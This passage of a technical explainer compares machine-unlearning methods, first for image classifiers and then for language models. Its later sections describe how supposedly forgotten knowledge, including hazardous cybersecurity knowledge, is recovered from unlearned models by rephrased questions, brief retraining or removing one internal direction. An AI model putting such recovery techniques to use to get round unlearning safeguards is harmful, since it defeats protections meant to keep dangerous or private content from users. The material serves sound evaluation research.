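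## Damage to other classes and how the methods compare

A network that has forgotten cats should become slightly better at recognising dogs, because it can no longer mislabel a dog as a cat. Retraining without a class often raises accuracy on the others for this reason. If accuracy on dogs falls instead, the unlearning method is probably the cause.

### Why similar classes suffer most

A training step on a cat photograph also changes the network's scores for other images with similar features. Suppose random relabelling trains the network to classify the cat as a truck. In the final layer, the step adds a multiple of the cat's features to the truck weight vector. Every other image's truck logit then rises in proportion to the dot product of its features with the cat's. If that dot product is 1 for the cat itself, 0.6 for a dog and 0.1 for a ship, a step that raises the cat's truck logit by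 1 raises the dog's by 0.6 and the ship's by 0.1.

When a network has many classes, average retain accuracy barely falls even if unlearning badly damages one retained class. Suppose a network recognises 100 classes with 80% accuracy on each, and an operator removes one. If accuracy on its nearest neighbour falls to 30% and the other 98 classes stay the same, the average over the 99 retained classes drops by 50/99 of a point, to about 79.5%. The same 50-point fall in one class would lower the average by 5.6 points on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, but by only 0.05 points on ImageNet, which has 1,000.

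### Forgetting part of a class

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, separately measured accuracy on the retained images most closely related to the forgotten ones. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100's 20 broad classes, each combining five of the original classes, then removed aquarium fish from "fish". The model was still meant to label the other four kinds "fish". In another test, they trained a vision transformer on ten broad groups of Tiny ImageNet classes, then tried to remove dogs while keeping the other mammals. The table gives accuracy on test images.

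| Method | Aquarium fish (forgotten) | Other fish | Other 95 classes | Dogs (forgotten) | Other mammals | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.0% | 80.0% | 85.3% | 89.4% | 95.0% | 93.3% |
| Retain-only fine-tuning | 62.3% | 77.8% | 83.9% | 88.3% | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 56.0% | 59.0% | 80.6% | 1.6% | 16.6% | 75.9% |
| SalUn | 3.0% | 34.9% | 71.8% | 5.7% | 55.8% | 73.0% |
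| SCRUB | 7.0% | 54.8% | 75.4% | 7.2% | 82.0% | 88.3% |
| DELETE | 0.7% | 2.8% | 82.1% | 0% | 37.3% | 89.6% |
| Cheng and colleagues | 2.3% | 78.2% | 81.1% | 3.1% | 91.3% | 88.9% |

After DELETE, the ResNet-18 recognised almost none of the other fish, but its average accuracy over all 99 retained classes fell only from 85.1% to 78.9%. It probably stopped recognising the other fish because DELETE's training target sets the probability of the forgotten image's label to zero. Here that label is "fish", which all five kinds share, so the network learns not to predict it. When a whole class is removed, neighbouring classes have their own outputs, so this result doesn't mean that forgetting cats with DELETE would severely reduce accuracy on dogs.

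Retraining doesn't bring forget accuracy to zero, just as it didn't for babies in the broad class "people". A network retrained without aquarium fish still labelled 38% of the aquarium fish training images as fish, and one retrained without dogs labelled 63% of the dog images as mammals. Cheng and colleagues deliberately aim for lower forget accuracy than retraining gives, because they want the model to disregard the forgotten images completely. That goal suits removing harmful content better than protecting privacy.

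Their method has two stages. The first raises the loss on the forget set, $L_f$, while holding the loss on the unrelated classes, $L_{\text{rem}}$, at its original value:

$$\min_\theta\; -L_f(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{rem}}(\theta) = L_{\text{rem}}(\theta_o)$$

A penalty enforces the constraint, and its weight $\lambda$ adjusts itself during training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \mu\,\big(L_{\text{rem}}(\theta) - L_{\text{rem}}(\theta_o)\big)$$

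If the loss on unrelated classes stays too high, $\lambda$ keeps growing until the penalty brings that loss down. This stage does not constrain the loss on the other fish classes, and accuracy on them falls to almost zero.

The second stage trains on the other fish to restore accuracy on them. Before each step, it removes the parts of the gradient that would change $L_f$ or $L_{\text{rem}}$. On the forget set, this protects only the average loss, so accuracy there can still rise. Suppose four photographs of aquarium fish each have a loss of 5. With 20 classes, a correct prediction has a loss of at most $\log 20$, or about 3.0, so the network mislabels all four. If the losses change to 0.1, 0.1, 9.9 and 9.9, the average is still 5, but the network now labels two of them correctly.

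To prevent this, the method also limits changes in the whole distribution of losses. It sorts the losses from the end of the first stage, $a_i$, and the current ones, $b_i$, and computes the Wasserstein-2 distance between them:

$$W_2 = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i - b_i)^2}$$

In the example this distance is 4.9, although the averages are equal. Removing bees from "insects" without this term left accuracy at 16.3% on bees and 86.7% on the other insects. Adding the term removed bees more thoroughly, lowering accuracy on them to 6.3%, but it also lowered accuracy on the other insects by about six points, to 80.9%.

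A simpler version used only the first stage but applied the constraint to all the retained images. It scored 72.8% on the other fish with 5.0% forget accuracy. That was better than every earlier method in the table that forgot as much, so much of the improvement seems to come from the constraint.

The operator also has to know which retained images are at risk. The researchers tried to identify them automatically by finding the retained images whose features were closest to those of the forgotten ones, and they report results comparable to those from using the known broad classes. The full method took 14 minutes, compared with 70 for retraining.

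ERASE, introduced in *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE* (Chakrabarti and Baranwal, 2026), changes the input image when someone uses the model instead of editing the network. The changes depend on the class and are designed to make the model fail on the forgotten subclass. Chakrabarti and Baranwal prove that, under certain conditions, this leaves predictions for the other subclasses of the same broad class intact. Because the weights stay the same, ERASE can't permanently damage the retained classes, but, like a filter on the outputs, it also doesn't remove any learned information from the model.

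### Correlation collapse

Choi and Na (2025), in *Distribution-Level Feature Distancing for Machine Unlearning*, describe a broader kind of damage they call correlation collapse, in which forgetting weakens the link between useful features and the correct labels. They removed the influence of particular people's photographs from networks that classify faces by attributes such as age or gender. Hair length and face shape help identify a person and also help the network judge gender, so raising the loss on that person's photographs can damage both uses.

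With ResNet-18, raising the loss reduced accuracy on gender from 90.2% to 17.3%, compared with 84.9% after retraining. On a task with three yes-or-no attributes, average accuracy fell from 92.1% to 44.9%. But accuracy fell by half a point or less when the task was to judge age or emotion.

The gender result may not be a collapse in the sense Choi and Na intend. A network that had lost the relevant features would be right about half the time on a balanced test set, but this one is right only 17% of the time, so swapping its two labels would raise accuracy to 83%. The features probably survived, and the final layer learned to use them in reverse. The damage also depends on the architecture. The published combined score for EfficientNet-B0 implies that its accuracy on gender stayed above 78% after the same treatment.

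Their remedy changes the pixels of the retained images so that the images' features move away from those of the forget set, while keeping the loss on the correct labels low. It then trains the network on the altered images. The distance between the two sets of features is measured by optimal transport, as the least total cost of moving one set of points onto the other. Accuracy after this treatment was 90.0% on gender and 91.3% on the three attributes. On emotion it fell from 75.4% to 66.1%, a larger drop than simply raising the loss had caused. These experiments removed individuals from every class rather than removing one whole class, so they are only indirect evidence about class removal.

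### Several classes, together or in sequence

A method that works for removing one class may fail when removing several. Hatami and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with a small convolutional network whose original accuracy was about 68%. With SSD, accuracy on the remaining classes was 66.2% after removing one class but 44.7% after removing five together. With gradient ascent, it was 59.2% after removing one and 7.4% after removing five. SalUn's results were nearly the same in both cases, at 67.8% and 67.5%.

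It also matters whether classes are removed together or one after another. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested both, using TREW to remove CIFAR-100 classes from ResNet-18. When classes are removed together, the training target for each forgotten image gives zero probability to all of them, so the model isn't trained to classify an automobile as a truck if both classes are being removed.

| Classes removed | Retain accuracy, together | Retain accuracy, in sequence |
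|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| 5 | 77.0% | 74.1% |
| 10 | 74.8% | 72.6% |

Removing classes together was two to three points better than removing them one at a time, perhaps because repeated edits accumulate errors. Each setting used its own random selection of classes, which may explain some of the difference. An operator could handle requests in batches, but a legal duty to erase personal data without undue delay limits how long requests can wait.

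Removing classes one after another can also undo earlier removals. Hatami and colleagues found this with SalUn and random relabelling when they removed CIFAR-10 classes one at a time. After the ninth removal, networks edited with either method correctly labelled about 78% of images from the nine forgotten classes, although accuracy on the ninth class was 0%.

The study's summary score for each round doesn't reflect this failure, because it multiplies retain accuracy by the error rate on only the newest forgotten class. SalUn therefore still scored 94.8 out of 100 in the final round. In every round, DAMP kept accuracy on all the forgotten classes at or near 0% and retain accuracy within about one point of retraining, but masking the outputs did equally well on both measures.

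### Accuracy on common ground

The table shows retain accuracy after one CIFAR-10 class is removed. The first three columns of results come from Hatami and colleagues, who averaged over five choices of class. The last comes from Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, who averaged over all ten. Forget accuracy was 0% for every edited network except the gradient ascent network in the last column, where it was 14.1%.

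| Method | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer | ResNet-18, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.60% | 84.80% | 73.89% | 94.74% |
| Retrained | 90.70% | 85.96% | 76.88% | 94.83% |
| Masking the output | 90.90% | 86.82% | 77.81% | not tested |
| DAMP | 90.33% | 86.20% | 76.47% | not tested |
| Random relabelling | 90.39% | 86.32% | 82.61% | 84.74% |
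| SalUn | 90.63% | 63.96% | 82.48% | 92.11% |
| SSD | 94.09% | 65.11% | 75.39% | not tested |
| Gradient ascent | 81.58% | 59.08% | 80.29% | 90.25% |
| TREW | not tested | not tested | not tested | 94.28% |

Masking has the best result in the first ResNet-18 column, ahead of retraining, but this is less impressive because masking can't lower retain accuracy. If the network already labelled a dog image correctly, "dog" had the highest logit, and removing the "cat" output leaves it highest.

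Retain accuracy 20 points below that of masking is a sign that a method has damaged the other classes. But a method can match masking without changing the model's features, so high retain accuracy doesn't show that the unlearning was thorough.

A method that scores higher than masking has not necessarily forgotten better. On the vision transformer, random relabelling scored almost five points higher than masking and nearly six higher than retraining. The original transformer was only 73.89% accurate, so it may simply have benefited from ten more epochs of training.

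Accuracy on ordinary test images can also understate the damage. Hatami and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 networks with small pixel changes designed to cause errors. Under the stronger of two attacks, a retrained network had 66.2% retain accuracy, and masking and DAMP each had about 65%. Fine-tuning with a new final layer had only 59.2%, although on unaltered images it had come within about a point of retraining for both convolutional networks.

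### Why SalUn's score differs by 28 points

SalUn's retain accuracy with ResNet-18 was 63.96% in one study and 92.11% in the other. Part of the gap comes from the original networks, which Hatami and colleagues trained for 50 epochs and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained for between 101 and 201. Compared with the original network in each study, SalUn lost 20.8 points in one and 2.6 in the other, so differences between the original networks don't explain most of the gap.

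The ranking of methods also differs between the two studies. SalUn, which is random relabelling with half of the weights frozen, scored 22 points below plain relabelling in one study and 7 points above it in the other. Hatami and colleagues gave both methods ten epochs with the same optimiser and default learning rate, and the two methods scored nearly the same on the other two networks. SalUn's failure on ResNet-18 alone suggests a problem with the settings or the code rather than with the method itself. SSD also scored within two points of SalUn on that network for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which is odd for such different methods.

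The studies also differ in how they set up the methods they compare against. Hatami and colleagues used one random seed and adjusted the settings for some datasets and networks. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used three seeds and based each method's training time on earlier work, which gave SalUn 15 epochs. The method that Hatami and colleagues call gradient ascent also trains on the retain set, which makes it closer to NegGrad+. In both studies, the researchers' own method ranks at or near the top, and each team had more reason to tune its own method well than to tune the others.

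### An independent benchmark

*Deep Unlearn* reduces this problem by tuning every method in the same way. It compares 18 methods on five datasets, using ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer. Three of the methods are classic baselines, seven are high-ranking entries from a 2023 unlearning competition, and eight are published methods, including SalUn, SCRUB and Fisher forgetting. The researchers tried 300 combinations of settings in three searches, each starting from a different original network. They then repeated each evaluation with ten random initialisations and tested more than 100,000 models in total.

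Two competition entries, Masked Small Gradients and Convolution Transpose, were the most consistent across datasets and networks, and both resisted the U-LiRA membership attack. Retain-only fine-tuning was also reliable once tuned. Gradient ascent did poorly throughout, and the researchers recommend NegGrad+ as a baseline instead. Random relabelling did well on some datasets but not others. The competition's best-performing method was less reliable on new datasets and networks, so rankings from one setting may not hold in others.

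These rankings don't carry over directly to class removal. The benchmark defines the forget set as a small part of the training data and measures test accuracy on the original mix of classes. This setup suits forgetting scattered images, where fine-tuning can do well by changing the model little, but the same small change can leave a whole class recognisable. A better comparison for class removal would tune the methods equally for whole classes, include masking as a baseline and score the nearest classes separately. *SUPREME* (2026) presents software for reproducible comparisons of image unlearning methods on several GPUs, which could make such a test easier.

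### Larger datasets and networks

Most of these comparisons use at most 100,000 training images. On the full ImageNet dataset, removing one class with Kodge and colleagues' projection method lowered a vision transformer's retain accuracy by 1.5 points on average. That loss could be spread evenly over the 999 retained classes, or 30 of them could have lost 50 points each. The ImageNet experiments that removed several classes at once mainly examined what remained in the features.

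Evidence on whether larger networks protect similar classes is mixed. Cheng and colleagues repeated the aquarium fish test with ViT-B, a vision transformer with about 86 million weights. After unlearning with SCRUB, accuracy on the other fish was 89.6%, close to the original 91.8% and far above the 54.8% with ResNet-18. After gradient ascent, it was only 15.2%.

Another experiment used ViT-B on CelebA, more than 200,000 celebrity photographs divided into four classes by gender and smile. The network had to forget the older faces without glasses in one class. After gradient ascent or DELETE, it misclassified every other face in that class, while accuracy on the remaining three classes rose slightly. None of these experiments used the largest vision transformers, which have billions of weights.

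## How forgetting a class differs from forgetting a text sequence

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability at each step. It has no label for a person or a topic. Unlearning usually targets a particular text, such as a phone number or a copyrighted passage that the model can reproduce.

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, believed they were the first to make a language model unlearn a specific sequence of tokens. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) had already tested something similar, removing a planted sentence containing a telephone number from a model that predicts text one character at a time.

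### Forgetting a string of tokens

For a sequence $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the training loss of a language model adds up the cross-entropy at every position:

$$L(x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Jang and colleagues raise this loss by gradient ascent, as others had done with the loss on a class's images.

The made-up sentence "Mira Holt's phone number is 731 0462" has seven tokens if each word or number counts as one, and a model can predict the last six from the text before them. Memorisation accuracy (MA) is the share of those predictable tokens that the model ranks first. A model that has memorised the sentence scores 100%. A model that never read it would probably still predict "number" after "phone" and "is" after "phone number", scoring two out of six, or 33%.

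The other measure, extraction likelihood (EL), lets the model continue the text from many starting points:

$$\text{EL}_n(x) = \frac{1}{T-n}\sum_{t=1}^{T-n} \text{overlap}_n\big(f(x_{<t}),\, x_{\ge t}\big)$$

The overlap is the share of $n$-token runs in the model's continuation $f(x_{<t})$ that also occur in the true continuation. Suppose $n = 2$ and the model continues "Mira Holt's phone" with "number is 555 0199". Only one of its three token pairs, "number is", occurs in the true continuation, so the overlap is 0.33. Jang and colleagues used $n = 10$ and passages of 200 tokens.

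They count a sequence as forgotten when both measures are no higher than their averages on 10,000 passages the model never saw. For the GPT-Neo models they tested, these thresholds were 30% to 34% for MA and 5.0% to 5.7% for EL. The table shows the effect of forgetting 32 passages at once.

| Parameters | EL, before and after | MA, before and after | Accuracy on nine language tasks | Dialogue score |
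|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 30.9%, 1.0% | 77.4%, 27.4% | 43.4%, 39.9% | 9.4, 2.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 67.6%, 1.9% | 92.2%, 30.4% | 49.8%, 49.7% | 11.5, 8.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 70.4%, 1.6% | 93.4%, 31.0% | 52.3%, 51.9% | 11.5, 11.1 |

The largest model lost little of its general ability, and Jang and colleagues put the cost at 3.5 million times less computation than retraining.

The thresholds set only an upper limit. After unlearning, EL was well below its value on unseen text, so the models were less likely to reproduce these passages than new ones. In one published example, the 1.3-billion-parameter model continued a list of publishers' addresses with garbled repetitions of "Publishers". A model retrained without that list would more likely have produced a plausible address, so the garbling could itself reveal that the text had been deleted, a version of the Streisand effect. An average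 over all kinds of text is also a rough standard for any one passage. Software licences exist in many near-identical copies, so a model retrained without one copy might still predict far more than 34% of it.

### The sentence beside the cat photograph

Jang and colleagues contrast forgetting text sequences with class unlearning, which they say aims for random performance on classes such as "cats" or "ships". They also note that an image classifier chooses among tens of classes, while a language model chooses among about 50,000 tokens at every position. However, a classifier retrained without a class scores below chance on that class, whereas a language model predicts unseen passages about 15,000 times as well as random guessing would.

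| | Cats in CIFAR-10 | One text sequence |
|---|---|---|
| What the model should lose | All cats, including those in new photographs | One exact string |
| Output | One of 10 labels for each image | One of about 50,000 tokens at each position |
| Chance level | 10% | 0.002% |
| Accuracy of a model that never saw it | 0% | 30–34% on average |
| Output the operator can cut | The "cat" weight vector and bias | None that belongs to the string alone |
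| Retraining as a reference | 33 minutes with ResNet-18 | Generally infeasible |

For the cat photograph, unlearning must change one prediction, perhaps from cat to dog. For the sentence, it should change only the two predictions that reveal the number and leave those for "number" and "is" unchanged. Plain gradient ascent lowers the probability of all six predicted tokens.

*A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025) attributes the greater difficulty of forgetting text to the larger output space. The reuse of the same outputs across many sequences probably matters more than the number of outputs. An operator can mask the label "cat" because it has no other use, but if "731" is part of a sequence to be forgotten, it also appears in prices and page numbers, and a model that could never write it would be worse at producing those. A filter can block the full string, but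 it leaves the weights unchanged and misses slightly reworded versions.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has tested a method called GRAM that gives a language model something closer to a removable output. GRAM adds groups of extra neurons to every layer, one group for each category of knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses. Training on text from such a category changes only that category's group, which the operator can remove later. As with SISA, the operator has to set this up before training. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in its production models.

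Without a retrained model to compare against, success has to be defined differently. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, argue that a retrained model can't serve as a direct reference, because retraining takes too much compute and outside auditors can't obtain the training data. They instead define success as the model no longer memorising the chosen content while keeping everything else. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) keeps the retrained model as its ideal but calls $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ certificates impractical for large language models.

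### How far forgetting should spread

The label "cat" determines which images a classifier should forget, but a sentence doesn't determine which related information a language model should forget along with it. By Jang and colleagues' measures, a model has forgotten a sentence once it no longer reproduces the wording, even if it can still correctly give a number from the sentence when asked.

Qiu and colleagues therefore separate requests to forget particular sequences from requests to forget an entity, such as a person or a book. Researchers usually handle an entity request by collecting texts about the entity and treating them as the sequences to forget, but they then also have to deal with the entity's links to other entities. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, point out that it can still be possible to infer a forgotten fact from related facts. For example, a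 model that has forgotten Mira Holt's city may retain the name of her employer and the location of its only office.

Unlearning can also damage knowledge that the model was meant to keep. Ko, Just and Fleming (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, found that in up to 98.7% of test cases, unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to questions that the original model could answer. Such losses may not show up in average scores on standard benchmarks.

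The amount of damage depends on the text and on how many passages the model forgets at once. When Jang and colleagues made a model forget eight passages at a time, its average accuracy on the nine tasks fell by 0.4 points for company emails and 4.5 points for patent documents. Forgetting 128 passages together did substantial harm, but forgetting them in four successive groups of 32 did almost none, and the earlier groups stayed forgotten. This is the opposite of TREW's result with image classes. The advantage of forgetting in groups may not last over many requests, since *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models* (2024) reports that repeated use of earlier methods significantly degraded the model.

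### What carried over from images

Most of the main ideas from image classifiers have a counterpart in text. Gradient ascent came first and brought its lack of a stopping point with it. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) fixes this by comparing the probability $\pi_\theta(x)$ that the model gives the text with the original model's $\pi_0(x)$:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

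This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is that of ordinary gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the text's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. With $\beta = 1$, that factor starts at 1 and drops to about 0.02 once the text is a hundredth as likely as before, so the updates weaken as the model forgets.

Relabelling needed more change to work on text. In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang fine-tuned language models on randomised labels and got near-random predictions on the examples used for forgetting. That works for tasks with a few possible answers, but random tokens in running text would teach a model to write nonsense. Researchers instead train it on substitute answers, such as a refusal or a plausible alternative. Most tokens in a forget text carry nothing sensitive, so some methods also give more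 weight to the important ones, such as the digits in the Mira Holt example.

Text unlearning also uses teachers, in the form of reference distributions that the model is trained to match. Some methods use a reference that gives every word in the vocabulary equal probability. This is even less like retraining than the uniform target is for a classifier, since it would also erase the model's tendency to predict "number" after "phone". Others build the reference by altering the data or the original model's logits. Representation misdirection (RMU) instead redirects the hidden activations that the forget text produces. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts twelve recent methods into three families that reflect this history: pushing the model's outputs away from the original, disturbing its internal representations, and training it to refuse.

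Weight masks carried over too, in a form that corrects a weakness of SalUn, whose mask ignores the retained classes. The Chinese news report *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* (王, 2026) describes a method from Hefei University of Technology for models that handle both text and images. The researchers train one set of weight changes on "I don't know" answers and another on knowledge to keep. They then block forgetting changes that are relatively large and point in the opposite direction to the changes for keeping. When they tested an older method, the model answered questions about a person's city and about hair colour in a photograph by repeating the same word, and a test that counted only leaked facts would have given it a high score.

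### The Microsoft Research study

Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) presents a controlled test of whether forgotten facts stay forgotten when someone asks about them differently. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues give the full results in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026). They used TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 fictitious authors. Because the authors are invented, researchers can add them to a model by fine-tuning and can also train a reference model that never saw some of them.

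Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open model with about three billion parameters, on all 200 authors, then applied six methods to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Forget Quality is higher when the model's behaviour on the forget questions more closely matches the reference model's. Two of the methods change only the model's input, not its weights, and their Forget Quality fell from 0.27 and 0.41 for two authors to 0.006 or less for 20.

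The other four methods went on to a harder test with two forgotten authors and 40 questions. A second language model rewrote each question in eight ways and revised the versions that failed. A third model scored from 0 to 1 how much of the correct answer each reply revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

| Method | Forget Quality | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | not applicable | 87.5% |
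| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO, a simpler form of NPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternatives | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

By this measure, even the best of the four methods removed less than a fifth of what the questions could recover, although three of them had looked almost the same as the reference model on plain questions.

The recovery rates probably overstate how much the models remembered. A human check of ten replies agreed with the automatic judge on seven. Of the other three, the judge had counted two plausible but wrong answers as recoveries and missed one real recovery. The comparison also lacks the most important baseline for hidden-layer probes, a reference model that never saw the forgotten authors. Such a model might well guess the study's printed example of a recovery, that an author surnamed Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City.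 Asking the reference model the same rewritten questions would show how many of the recoveries were guesses.

Plain questions in seven other languages revealed far less, with 33 recoveries in 1,116 attempts (2.95%). The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, but the test measured word overlap with the reference answer, so it may have missed some correct answers in other scripts.

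### Finding suppression in text and in images

Further training can also reveal hidden knowledge. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts, then tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first group. The models regained at least 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. According to the abstract on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, unlearning may look more robust when tested on facts added by fine-tuning than on facts from the original training. TOFU's facts are added by fine-tuning, so this bias is opposite to the one from lucky guesses.

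Linear probes can learn the missing class during the test, and recovery tests have a similar problem. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, found that some evaluations put substantial new information into the model and may teach it the answer again. Deeb and Roger's design largely avoids this by testing facts that the retraining left out. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) rejects another popular test, which optimises numerical inputs instead of words until the model produces the forgotten text.

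In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked inside language models that others had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 gives the figures in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Some of the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. But when the researchers removed the option letters and compared the probabilities of the full answers, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

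With gradient ascent, NPO and two related methods, the answer seemed to form in the middle layers before later layers suppressed it. This is the closest parallel in text to lowering a class's bias. Other methods acted more like a hidden switch that disrupted the model's computation when the text was about cybersecurity. For two methods, removing a single direction from the internal signal raised the share of questions where the model ranked the correct answer first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

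Suppressed knowledge is easier to expose through queries in a language model than in a classifier. A classifier whose "cat" output is masked never predicts "cat", whatever photographs a user submits, so detecting what it retains about cats requires probing its internal features. A user can put the same question to a language model in more ways than its operator can train against, so a rephrased question may still draw out the suppressed text.

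Proving that the knowledge came from the deleted data is often harder for text, because there is seldom a retrained model to show what a model would output without that data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) finds no standard evaluation that reliably separates suppressed behaviour from real forgetting. Random strings, such as Mira Holt's seven-digit number, are an exception. A model that never read the number has about a one-in-ten-million chance of guessing it, so if an unlearned model produces it without being given any of its digits, no retrained model is needed for comparison.
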